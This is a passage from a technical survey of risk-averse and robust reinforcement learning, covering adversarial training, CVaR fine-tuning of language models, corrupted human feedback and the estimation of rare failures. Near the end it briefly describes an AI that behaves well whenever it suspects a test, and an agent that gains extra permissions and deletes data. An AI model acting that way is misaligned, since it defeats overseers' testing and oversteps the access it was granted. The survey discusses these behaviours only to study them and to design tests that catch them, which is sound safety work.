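Recent methods try to keep the adversary from inventing conditions that are too unlikely. Kim and Sreenath limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

Σ p(s′) ln( p(s′)/p̂(s′) ) ≤ ε,

where p̂ describes the normal dynamics and ε is the budget. Within this limit, the lowest possible mean value of the next state is

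max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) ln E[e^(−ηV)] − ε/η },

with the expectation taken under the normal dynamics. The first term is the entropic risk measure with β = η. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e^(−ηV), which tilts sampling towards low returns.

In the maze, a budget of 0.0031 is enough to make the two paths equal in value. The adversary uses it to raise the guard's probability from 20% to 22.1% and the mean payment from 32 to 36.2, so the short path is worth 10 − 8 = 2. With a budget of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, the short path's worst-case mean is about −131, which is its entropic value at risk at α = 0.05.

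Finding the best η at every step would be slow, so Kim and Sreenath train a network to predict it from the state and action. They also train the agent in a set of simulators with different physical properties, giving more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. In tests on a simulated walking robot, removing either part made the agent less robust, and removing both made it even less robust.

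They then had a simulated drone steer a load on a cable along a set course. In the harder test, the load weighed 0.5 kg and the cable was 1 m long, each at least twice the largest value used in training, and the random forces could be twice as strong as in training. The table gives the average tracking error in centimetres, excluding episodes that ended in a crash.

| Method | Normal conditions | Harder conditions | Crashes |
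|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with random simulators | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Pinto and colleagues' method | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

Kim and Sreenath's method lost very little performance in normal conditions, but it needed more computation per step. The crash rates come from 20 episodes, and a drone that crashes on 14% of flights would complete 20 flights without a crash about 5% of the time. The simulators have fixed, deterministic physics, and Kim and Sreenath say that randomness within a known environment is outside the scope of their method.

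### Quantiles and protected rewards

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, identify two errors in ordinary adversarial training. The worst case is hard to find, so the agent may train against a weak adversary and seem safer than it is. The set of allowed adversaries may also include implausible ones, which makes the agent too pessimistic. They note that these errors do not cancel out. Their method finds the worst distribution of adversaries and trains the agent to maximise a low quantile of its return under that distribution. They report better robustness than earlier methods, and offer a version that needs less computation and performs almost as well.

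Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the damage instead. In every state, an agent that adapts to the attack must still be able to achieve at least

worst-case value + c × (normal value − worst-case value),

where c is a share between 0 and 1. (They call it α, but it has nothing to do with the tail level.) Suppose again that the guard may be present in up to 30% of the maze's episodes. The short path is then worth 3.6 normally and 0.4 at worst. With c = 0.3, the adversary can push it down to 1.36 and the agent takes the long path. With c = 0.7, it can go no lower than 2.64 and the agent takes the short path.

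Schott and colleagues first compared the methods in a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 1 in some squares along the way. Against an unrestricted adversary with a large uncertainty set, the best policy was to avoid the path to the goal, but with c = 0.3 the agent reached the goal.

They then retrained a simulated running robot against attacks on its sensor readings. At every value of c, the robot still ran well without an attack, and c = 0.7 gave the best results across attacks of different sizes. Robots trained against attacks of one fixed size did well mainly at that size. Training against attacks of random sizes worked over a wider range but gave lower returns than c = 0.7. These results come from a single robot, and Schott and colleagues left neural-network experiments with changed transitions for future work.

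A guaranteed share can also leave the agent with no reason to be cautious. If the uncertainty set is so large that the worst attack reduces every option to the same minimum value, the guaranteed share keeps the options in their normal order. Schott and colleagues prove that the agent's best policy is then the same as it would be without an adversary, so the designer still has to choose a sensible uncertainty set.

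### Not knowing the odds

An uncertainty set treats every model inside it alike, although data usually make some more plausible than others. The percentile criterion uses this information. The designer starts with a probability distribution over possible models, based on the data, and looks for the policy with the highest value of

VaR_α( J(π, p̃) ),

where p̃ is a model drawn from that distribution. With α = 0.05, the policy's mean return is at least this high in 95% of the plausible models.

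The percentile criterion applies the same VaR as before to the spread of mean returns across possible environments, whereas the earlier objectives concerned the spread of returns across episodes in one known environment. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish risk-averse training, which deals with chance, from robust training, which deals with an unknown model.

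More data can change which path the percentile criterion favours, but not the short path's CVaR. Suppose the designer knows the guard's mean payment but has to estimate how often the guard appears, and starts by treating every probability as equally likely. If the guard appears in 20 of the first 100 recorded episodes, there is a 5% chance that the true probability is above 27%. At 27%, the short path is worth about 1.2, so the criterion favours the long path. If the guard appears in 200 of 1,000 episodes, the 5% limit falls to 22%, where the short path is worth 2.9 and the criterion favours it. The short path's CVaR is about −66 in both cases.

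The percentile criterion is NP-hard to optimise exactly, so designers usually build an uncertainty set that contains the true model with high probability and optimise the worst case within it. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be far too cautious. In one of its examples, an action gives a reward of 0.25 in two outcomes and −1 in a third, and the probabilities are uncertain. The usual kind of set guarantees an average reward of 0.025 at α = 0.2, but the percentile itself is about 0.15 (the paper gives 0.17).

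The set is too large because it has to protect every possible policy at once. Lobo and colleagues instead apply VaR to the uncertain model at each step, which amounts to using a smaller set that depends on the values the agent has learned. They tested the method on a shop deciding how much stock to order, and scored each policy by the mean return it reached in 95% of the plausible models. Their method scored 458. The usual sets scored between 199 and 454, depending on their shape, and those based on a general statistical bound scored 0, the return from doing no business. A less strict method scored slightly higher than theirs, at 461.

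### Are worst-case agents too cautious?

The main objection to adversarial training is that the agent prepares for events that will not happen and does its ordinary job worse as a result. The grid agent that avoided the path to its goal and the shop that earned nothing are clear examples. In the drone test, the two older methods' tracking errors in normal conditions were 12% and 21% higher than ordinary PPO's.

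By contrast, the hopper of Rajeswaran and colleagues lost almost nothing, the drone of Kim and Sreenath lost 0.1 cm, and two of Pinto and colleagues' robots improved. In these tasks, though, the skills that help a robot withstand a push also help it move well in general, so caution sacrifices little performance. In the maze, avoiding the guard always lowers mean return by 1.6, so results from walking robots are weak evidence about tasks with that kind of trade-off.

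The objection is therefore strongest against large uncertainty sets, especially rectangular ones, where the worst case can occur in every state at once, and much weaker against adversaries with a budget based on data. A designer can test for over-caution by gradually raising the adversary's budget and measuring the return without the adversary. If that return drops sharply while the results under disturbance barely improve, the budget is too large.

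Training an agent together with a learned attacker doubles the computation and data required, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* by Liang, Sun and colleagues. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) avoids this by estimating the worst-case return from ordinary training episodes, and reports the highest worst-case returns and shortest training times of the robust methods it tested. Both papers study attacks on the agent's observations.

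Another option that takes little extra computation is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for varied behaviour. In a test by Ashlag and colleagues, an agent with a bonus for visiting many different states often found a way round an unexpected obstacle. But they also prove that entropy bonuses cannot, in general, replace training against changed transition probabilities, and that these bonuses can make the tail of the returns arbitrarily worse.

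### When to prefer an adversary

A tail objective is the better choice when the designer trusts the simulator's probabilities and the danger comes from chance. It is easy to interpret as the mean return over the worst 5% of episodes, whereas a limit on an adversary's force has no such interpretation. An adversary that only lowers the mean return may also leave the agent exposed to chance, as in the maze with a 24% limit.

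An adversary is more useful when the simulator may be wrong, when a real opponent may interfere, or when a disaster requires a series of disturbances that would almost never occur together by chance. The kinds of changes it can make matter as much as its strength. An adversary limited by a KL budget, like the reweighting behind CVaR, cannot add outcomes that the simulator never produces. One that applies forces can create such outcomes, but only of the kinds the designer has allowed.

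A designer who distrusts the simulator and also fears bad luck can let an adversary choose the conditions and train the agent on its worst episodes under them. Each method makes the agent more cautious, so the adversary's budget should be smaller, and α larger, than if either method were used alone. In the maze, an adversary that can raise the guard's probability to 30% lowers the short path's CVaR at α = 0.05 from −66 to −79.

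## Tail training on robots and language models

Most of the evidence for tail training comes from mazes, simulated machines and financial models. Physical robots and language models are harder tests because trials on hardware are slow and few, and a language model gets its score from another model that makes mistakes.

### A drone, a car and two walking robots

In four projects, one on a drone, one on a model car and two on four-legged robots, agents learn the distribution of the remaining return and choose actions by its lower tail. This rule does not optimise the CVaR of the whole episode, so α in these projects only sets how cautious the agent is.

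In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023) taught a 27.5-gram drone to reach a goal among obstacles that it detects with only four laser beams. They trained one network in simulation and drew a new α for each episode, so a user can set α in flight. An adaptive version automatically lowers α when the lower half of the predicted returns spreads out and raises it when the spread shrinks. The table gives the results in 100 simulated environments with twelve obstacles each.

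| α | Mean return | Reached goal | Crashed | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| 0.25 | 21.6 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| 0.1 | 20.4 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| adaptive | 24.9 | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

At α = 0.1 the drone crashed less than half as often as at α = 1, the risk-neutral setting. It ran out of time in 24% of flights, but its mean return was still higher than at α = 1. Risk-neutral training had therefore not found the policy with the highest mean return, and some of the benefit of caution came from making up for that. Even the adaptive drone crashed in 15% of flights, so the worst tenth of its flights may all have been crashes.

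The team then flew the real drone among artificial trees, boards and cylinders, 15 times at each of three settings of α. It crashed five times at α = 1 and never at α = 0.1 or with adaptive α. The adaptive flights took roughly 15% to 20% less time than those at α = 0.1. Fifteen flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 18%. In front of a U-shaped obstacle, the drone got stuck in the corner at every setting, probably because it had rarely met that shape in training.

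Those failures happened after training, whereas *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) aims to reduce failures during training, because its one-tenth-scale car learns by driving a real course. Several networks predict the car's returns, and the method pools their predictions before taking the CVaR. Suppose four of five networks predict a return of 10 with certainty, and the fifth predicts a 20% chance of a crash with a return of 0. The pooled chance of a crash is 4%, so the mean is 9.6, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 6. A danger that only one network predicts therefore lowers the CVaR considerably. The CVaR also controls a speed limit, which starts low and rises as the networks become confident about higher speeds.

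The real car failed twice during tail training and four times during training with soft actor-critic. Two of the soft actor-critic failures happened above 2 m/s, and none of the tail-training failures did. The tail-trained car also ended up faster, at 3.32 m/s against 2.92 m/s. The failure counts are tiny, and if both methods were equally prone to failure, six failures would split at least this favourably by chance 34% of the time.

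The simulated results are much stronger. On bumpy ground, over five training runs of 250,000 steps, the car averaged 100 rollovers per run, compared with 363 for soft actor-critic. Its final speed was also higher, at 4.59 m/s compared with 4.23 m/s. The average rose to 165 rollovers without the special treatment of uncertainty and to 152 without the adaptive speed limit. Speed fell sharply only at α of 0.05 or below. The rollovers were counted only during training, so they don't show how often the finished policy crashes.

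In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) let the operator of a walking robot called ANYmal adjust its behaviour from cautious to bold. Besides CVaR, they used the Wang measure, which shifts weight towards the worst returns without ignoring the others. With its parameter set to 1, the worst 5% of returns receive 26% of the weight.

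On a simulated obstacle course, the robot at its cautious setting descended steep stairs safely on every attempt but would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. At its bold setting, it usually got over the barrier but fell on the stairs in most attempts. The real robot's behaviour at steps of various heights also changed with the risk setting. The measurements of return and falls at different settings come from one training run per method.

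Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained an Aliengo robot at α = 0.5 in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, and report that the physical robot coped with pushes, shifting loads and difficult ground. They also propose switching between a cautious and an ordinary policy based on the interquartile range of the predicted return. This range excludes the tails, so it is a poor indicator of rare disasters.

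### What counts as an episode for a language model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and reinforcement learning treats each token as an action. The state is the text so far, and an episode runs from the prompt to the end of the response. A reward model scores the response, and the return is this score, usually minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. When the reward model is trained on people's choices between responses, researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

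For a language model, randomness comes from the choice of prompt and from sampling each token from the model's predicted probabilities. The reward model also makes errors, but a fixed reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same text. There is no equivalent of the guard in the maze, because the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token.

For a given prompt, then, a model that always gave the highest-scoring response would have the best mean score and the best CVaR at every α. The penalty for drifting doesn't change this. Write the return of response y as

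G(y) = r(y) − λ ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ),

where r is the score, π₀ is the original model and λ sets the size of the penalty. The mean of G is highest when π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ). Substituting this policy into the formula gives the same G for every response, so the CVaR equals the mean at every α. No other policy can do better, because a CVaR never exceeds its mean.

A tail objective would therefore not help a model with unlimited capacity and perfect training. Real models have limited capacity and training, and the tail objective directs both towards the prompts and responses that score worst.

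### Fine-tuning against toxic and harmful text

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, to continue film reviews positively and to continue online comments and web text without toxicity. Training used all 128 responses in each batch for the first 30 updates and then gradually fewer, down to the worst 40% for film reviews and the worst 20% for comments. The update is ordinary PPO on the selected responses, so it can make the least bad of them more likely, whereas the exact CVaR gradient gives none of them a positive weight.

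Scores improved both on average and on the worst prompts. For GPT-2 on web text, the average score rose from 4.29 with ordinary RLHF to 4.58, and the score on the worst prompts rose from 2.44 to 2.83. For GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, the average film-review score rose from 1.01 to 1.24, and the score on the worst prompts rose from −1.51 to −1.11. Each of these comparisons is based on one training run. Over three runs, GPT-2's film-review score on the worst prompts rose from −1.16 to −0.44, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51.

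The "tail" in these results consists of prompts that were already negative or toxic, so an average over them would miss a rare toxic answer to an innocent prompt. The same classifier supplied the training reward and scored the results.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes CVaR separately for each prompt, over several sampled responses. It trains a single model with an adjustable α. A second network predicts a threshold for each prompt and α. Responses above the threshold all get the same credit, much as in Return Capping, and those below it lose 1/α for each unit they fall short.

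The table compares the adjustable model with models trained at one fixed α using the method of Chaudhary and colleagues. All are 70-million-parameter versions of Pythia. Scores are averages over five seeds, and higher is better.

| Test | Trained at α = 0.9 | Trained at α = 0.1 | Adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, worst 20% | 5.57 | 8.48 | 8.54 |
| Harmful answers, worst 80% | 8.74 | 9.14 | 9.19 |
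| Toxic text, worst 20% | −0.292 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| Toxic text, worst 80% | −0.094 | −0.086 | −0.083 |
| Film reviews, worst 20% | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews, worst 80% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

On harmful answers, training on the worst tenth improved even the average over the worst 80%. This fits the argument that improving the tail need not lower the average. On film reviews, the two fixed models seem to show a trade-off, but their scores varied by about 0.25 between seeds.

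Liu, Wu and colleagues also had a separate language model, Gemma 4, judge the responses. It rated the adjustable model about as highly as models trained for each α, so the result does not depend entirely on the original classifiers. For harmful answers, the judge scored safety, so a useless answer could still score well. The smallest α in training was 0.1, so these experiments provide little evidence about harmful outputs that occur once in thousands of responses.

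### When the feedback is wrong

People who compare responses can make mistakes or deliberately mislead the model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (September 2026) analyses how this affects static CVaR. A person compares the agent's behaviour with a fixed reference in each of K episodes, and an adversary may flip up to C of the answers. The method gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features of the reward, because a false answer there would do the most damage.

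The main theorem concerns regret, the gap between the best possible CVaR and that of the agent's policy, added up over all episodes. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the regret grows no faster than

(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is smaller when people's answers reveal less about differences in reward. Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.05 doubles the first term, which is present even with honest answers, and quadruples the second, which comes from the false ones. The tail objective can give an episode up to 1/α times its ordinary weight, and any error in its reward grows with it.

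A second theorem covers unknown transition probabilities and adds another term proportional to 1/α. Both theorems assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner knows an upper limit on the number of flips, and that it can solve its planning problem exactly.

In the experiments, which involve no language model, the agent picks one of nine options, which leads at random to one of four outcomes. With α = 0.2, 20 flipped answers and 6,000 episodes, average regret over ten trials was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the attack. Regret was about twice as high without the special weighting. A version that ignored the possibility of false answers sometimes had lower regret, but its error margins became unreliable. With 80 flips, they failed to contain the true reward in every trial.

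### Rewarding the best of many attempts

Some training methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, pursue the opposite aim. They reward the best of k attempts, whose expected score is

∫₀¹ k u^(k−1) VaR_u(G) du.

The weight k u^(k−1) rises as outcomes improve, but a coherent measure's weights must never do so. With k = 8, the best 5% of attempts get 34% of the weight and the worst 5% get almost none. In the maze, an agent judged by the best of eight episodes would take the short path even if the guard's mean payment were a million, because the guard is almost never there in all eight.

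This aim suits mathematics, where a proof checker can easily discard failed attempts, but not driving, where every attempt affects the passengers.

Like lower-tail training, best-of-many training concentrates on problems that the model usually fails. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, at least one of eight attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. A small increase in p raises this probability about 90 times as much at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5. However, best-of-many training allows terrible answers to these problems as long as one attempt succeeds.

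### Harms that the reward does not register

If the guard in the maze took something the reward doesn't count, even the most cautious agent would walk past as if there were no guard. Robots and language models trained this way would likewise ignore losses that their reward doesn't count.

In the simulation of Stachowicz and Levine, a rollover ends the episode with zero reward. The agent loses the speed reward it would have earned later, but receives no extra penalty for damage to the car. In one example from Chaudhary and colleagues, the prompt describes a film as awful and its plot as stupid, and the tail-trained model's continuation describes the acting as fantastic. The classifier gives this a good score because it measures sentiment, not whether the review makes sense.

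Designers can add the missing harm to the reward, but the size of the penalty still matters. Shi and colleagues added penalties for dangerous movements, each applied with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The penalty for tilting sideways by more than 1 radian is 100, which averages 0.01 per step, while keeping to the commanded speed earns up to 5 per step. At α = 0.5, the CVaR can at most double the weight of the penalty, to 0.02. If the objective did make the robot steadier, ordinary variation in its returns probably contributed more than these penalties.

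A reward model can also flag harmless responses as harmful. Suppose it correctly flags 0.5% of responses and wrongly flags another 2%. At α = 0.05, all the flagged responses fall in the tail, and four-fifths of them are harmless. Training would then mostly teach the language model to avoid false alarms. As a check, Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, but they leave this for later work.

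## Testing for failures too rare to appear in ordinary test runs

However an agent was trained, its failure rate has to be measured before people rely on it. Percentile plots already have a large sampling error at the 1st percentile, so failures that happen once in 100,000 episodes need a different kind of test.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a tester freezes the policy, runs n independent episodes and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% at

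p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

so the tester can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. After 300 clean episodes, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To get the bound down to one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million clean episodes. If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The bound applies only to the policy and conditions tested. If the developer retrains the agent to remove a failure, the count starts again from zero.

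Measuring a failure rate takes even more episodes than bounding it. Estimating the rate with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a Go2 walking robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 episodes. For a failure rate of one in a billion, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) puts the requirement at 10¹¹ episodes.

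### Making failures common and correcting for it

Accelerated testing reduces the number of test runs needed by using the same importance weights that some training methods use to include rare events. During testing, the policy stays fixed, and the aim is only to estimate its failure probability.

1. Define failure exactly, for example as a return below some threshold.
2. List the random events that the simulator controls, with their real probabilities.
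3. Choose a sampling distribution that makes failures common, and run the policy under it.
4. Give each episode its importance weight (real probability divided by sampling probability).
5. Add up the weights of the failed episodes and divide by the total number of episodes.

In the simplified maze, a failure is a return below −310. On the short path, this happens when the guard takes more than 320, which has a probability of 0.2 × e^(−10), or about 1 in 110,000. Plain testing would need 11 million episodes to measure this rate with a standard error of 10%. If the tester instead puts the guard in every episode and raises the mean payment from 32 to 352, about 40% of episodes fail. Each of these counts as a tiny fraction of a failure, such as 0.000026 for an episode with a payment of 400. The tester then needs about 1,330 episodes for the same accuracy.

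A test that produces more failures is not always better. With a mean payment of 3,200, 90% of episodes would fail, but the tester would need to run about 5,450 episodes. Most of the payments would be far larger than any likely in reality, so a few episodes with payments just above 320 would account for most of the total weight.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two effects. With N episodes, the squared relative error of the estimate is on average

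(1/N) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ],

where r is the share of sampled episodes that fail and D measures how unevenly the weights are spread among the failures. For the sampler with a mean payment of 352, the first term is 1.5 and the second is 11.8, so uneven weights cause most of the error.

### Samplers that learn where the failures are

The ideal sampling distribution produces only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities:

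q*(τ) = p(τ)/μ if episode τ is a failure, and 0 otherwise.

Here p(τ) is the real probability of the episode and μ is the probability of failure. Every weight p/q* then equals μ, so a single episode would give μ exactly. But the tester can't construct q* without already knowing μ, which the test is supposed to find.

A program can approach the ideal sampler, q*, gradually. If the simulator has no randomness beyond the events being sampled, q* multiplies the real probability of each event by the chance of failure after the event, divided by the chance of failure before it. For example, if the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 and an event with a probability of 0.1 would raise it to 1 in 200, q* produces that event half the time. The chances of failure are unknown, but a program can learn them from experience, as an agent learns a value function.

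In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary to cause failures by controlling the random events at each step, and used a value function to estimate the probability of failure from each state. In one test, a car turned left at a junction while the adversary drove an oncoming vehicle. The true crash rate was 1.7 per million episodes, so ordinary testing would have needed 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The adversary learned to cause crashes in 75% of episodes, and the estimated crash rate settled after about 1,000 episodes.

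Over five runs, the estimate averaged 2.8 in a million. Its standard deviation, 2.9 in a million, was larger than the true rate. A thousand episodes were therefore enough to find the crashes and give the rough order of magnitude of their rate, but the estimate from a single run could be several times too high or too low.

In 2022, Corso and colleagues adapted policy gradients to estimate the probability of rare failures. They tested a controller that keeps a pendulum upright while random forces push it. The controller fails in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes. With 50,000 episodes, a single sampler that learned which forces to apply gave estimates that were off by 51% on average, because it usually found only one of the two directions in which the pendulum can fall. Using two samplers, which specialised in different directions, cut the error to 10%. In early trials, however, the method failed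 when there were many random quantities to control at each step.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) improved on this method in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. Their program counts near misses as partial failures, so the sampler can learn from them before it has sampled a real failure. It also keeps a set of past episodes and replaces them only gradually, which makes learning steadier. The table shows the average error of each method with 50,000 episodes per estimate.

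| System | Failures per 100,000 | Plain testing | Corso and colleagues | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 94% | 9% |

The "true" failure rates are estimates from 10 million ordinary episodes, which contain only about 200 pendulum failures. The pendulum's reference rate is therefore uncertain by about 7%, so the new method's error there is too small to measure reliably.

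More recent work has moved to commercial systems and language models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system with two learned search methods. Both found failures where plain testing found none, and the slower method found more varied and more probable failures. Finding failures shows developers what to repair, but not, by itself, how often the failures happen.

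Yang and colleagues estimate how often a language model produces a given rare output when it answers the same prompt many times. They sample from a copy of the model trained to produce that output more often. The training penalises the copy for departing from the original, and the penalty is stronger when the importance weights become too uneven. The training signal need not match the failure exactly. To study an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, a tester could train the copy to use the delete command more often, since any harmless deletions would count as zero in the final estimate.

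Tests of the method covered more than 300 rare outputs from two models, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Many of these outputs were single words or word fragments, because their true probabilities can be calculated accurately. For probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to train the copy. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but nobody has yet shown the same accuracy for complicated harmful behaviour.

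### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A learned sampler needs some failures or near misses to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) took them from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They trained a network on these episodes to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. The tester then runs the final agent mostly in the conditions with the highest predicted risk, and uses importance weights to correct the estimated failure rate for this oversampling.

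In experiments with a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot, ordinary testing sometimes missed failures even when it used as much computation as training had. The new method found failures and estimated their rates in minutes or hours instead of days.

The method depends on the final agent failing in roughly the same situations as earlier versions of it. If, late in training, an agent stops crashing in fog but starts misjudging bridges, a tester guided by the old data will still look for failures in fog. Tail training may make such a shift more likely, because it changes the agent's behaviour most in the conditions where it used to fail. Xu and colleagues also criticise the method for choosing only an episode's starting conditions, and so ignoring failures that build up through later events.

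### How an estimate goes wrong

The most dangerous error is to miss a type of failure. In the junction test of Xu and colleagues, a rival method produced crashes even more often than their own method, but its estimates of the crash rate were close to zero in every run. They suspect that it had concentrated on a few kinds of crash. Because its estimates barely varied, a tester who judged methods by consistency would have trusted it most.

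The same thing can happen in the maze. Suppose the short path also has the trapdoor, which raises the true failure rate to about 1 in 1,000, but the tester has adjusted only the guard. In about a quarter of tests with 1,330 episodes, the trapdoor never opens and the estimate stays near 1 in 110,000. More episodes would not fully correct this, because the sampler puts the guard in every episode, so it never produces the 80% of trapdoor falls that happen without a guard.

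A sampler that can produce every type of failure may still produce some too rarely. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, split equally between two types. The sampler produces the first type in half of its episodes and the second in one in 100,000. In 99% of tests with 1,000 episodes, the second type never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining 1%, a single episode with a huge weight makes the estimate about 50 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but almost every test underestimates the failure rate. As Yang and colleagues point out, the observed weights can look perfectly uniform when an important type of failure is missing from the sample.

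Several methods try to limit these errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on very low error rates in language models, mixes some ordinary conditions into the sampler. If a tenth of the samples come from ordinary conditions, no weight can exceed 10. This limits the damage from a bad sampler, but a small number of ordinary episodes will rarely reveal a new type of failure. Corso and colleagues found no benefit from this mixing in their pendulum test. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains several samplers together and pushes them apart, so they are more likely to cover different failures.

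None of this corrects errors in the simulator. If the guard's real mean payment is 40 rather than the simulated 32, the true failure rate in the maze is seven times the estimate, however many episodes the tester runs. If the real maze has a trapdoor that the simulator lacks, the estimate omits the failures it causes.

### Estimating risk from inside the network

All of these methods need to produce at least one failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of failure from the network's internal calculations, without finding an input that causes failure. One of the center's concerns is an AI system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system might fail so rarely that testers would never see it happen, but its internal structure could still show that harmful behaviour is possible.

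Suppose a program flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No practical amount of sampling could measure this probability, but we can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual features.

For a whole network, the center describes a layer-by-layer version. It starts with a probability distribution over inputs, approximates the distribution of values in the first layer, and then uses each layer's distribution to approximate the next, until it reaches the output. The simplest version treats the values in every layer as normally distributed.

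The center itself considers this version fundamentally flawed, because each approximation loses information about how the network calculated its values. For example, suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next calculates it again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but an estimator that treats them as independent coin flips would put the probability of a match at 50%.

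The center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports tests of methods for estimating how often a random input would make a small language model choose a particular next token. The models had one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of input, the researchers picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use as much computation as about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events.

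The best method that used the model's internal state split the final state into two uncorrelated parts. It treated the parts as independent and recombined them across samples, which turned n real samples into n² artificial ones. Its estimates were better than those from plain sampling but worse than those from two importance sampling methods.

The case for internal methods therefore rests on problems where nobody can find a failing input. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so that finding one that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. This shows that such problems exist, but not that the probability of dangerous behaviour in a trained network would be as easy to estimate.

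Since then the center has turned to theory. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes an algorithm that estimates a simple network's mean output more efficiently than sampling does, on average over networks with random weights. A trained network has structure that random weights lack, and the algorithm would need a description of that structure. The researcher says the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding such a description. Developers therefore cannot yet use internal estimates to certify a trained agent, and importance sampling is more practical for now.

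### When a single failure is too many

A failure rate is useful only if someone decides what rate is acceptable. In his 2016 essay *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano considers events so bad that we are unwilling to let them happen even once. An overseer decides whether an episode is catastrophic by looking at its transcript, meaning everything the agent observed and did. An episode counts only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation it could reasonably be expected to handle.

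The agent can consult the overseer during training but not while acting in the real world, where it fails if it produces even one catastrophic transcript. Christiano judges a training method by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs.

In principle, the trainer could search every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever the agent produced a catastrophic transcript, the trainer would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. This would take far too long, so Christiano suggests replacing the search with an adversary that wins if it brings about a catastrophe. The agent moves on to a real episode only after the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row. Christiano expects serious problems with this approach and does not think it can work on its own.

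Christiano assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah points out that no such policy can exist if the overseer judges only by results, because an environment could cause a disaster regardless of what the agent did. The overseer therefore has to judge the agent's decisions, and the method can prevent only disasters that the agent could have foreseen. In the maze, the overseer would have to decide whether taking the short path was unacceptable even when the guard was away.

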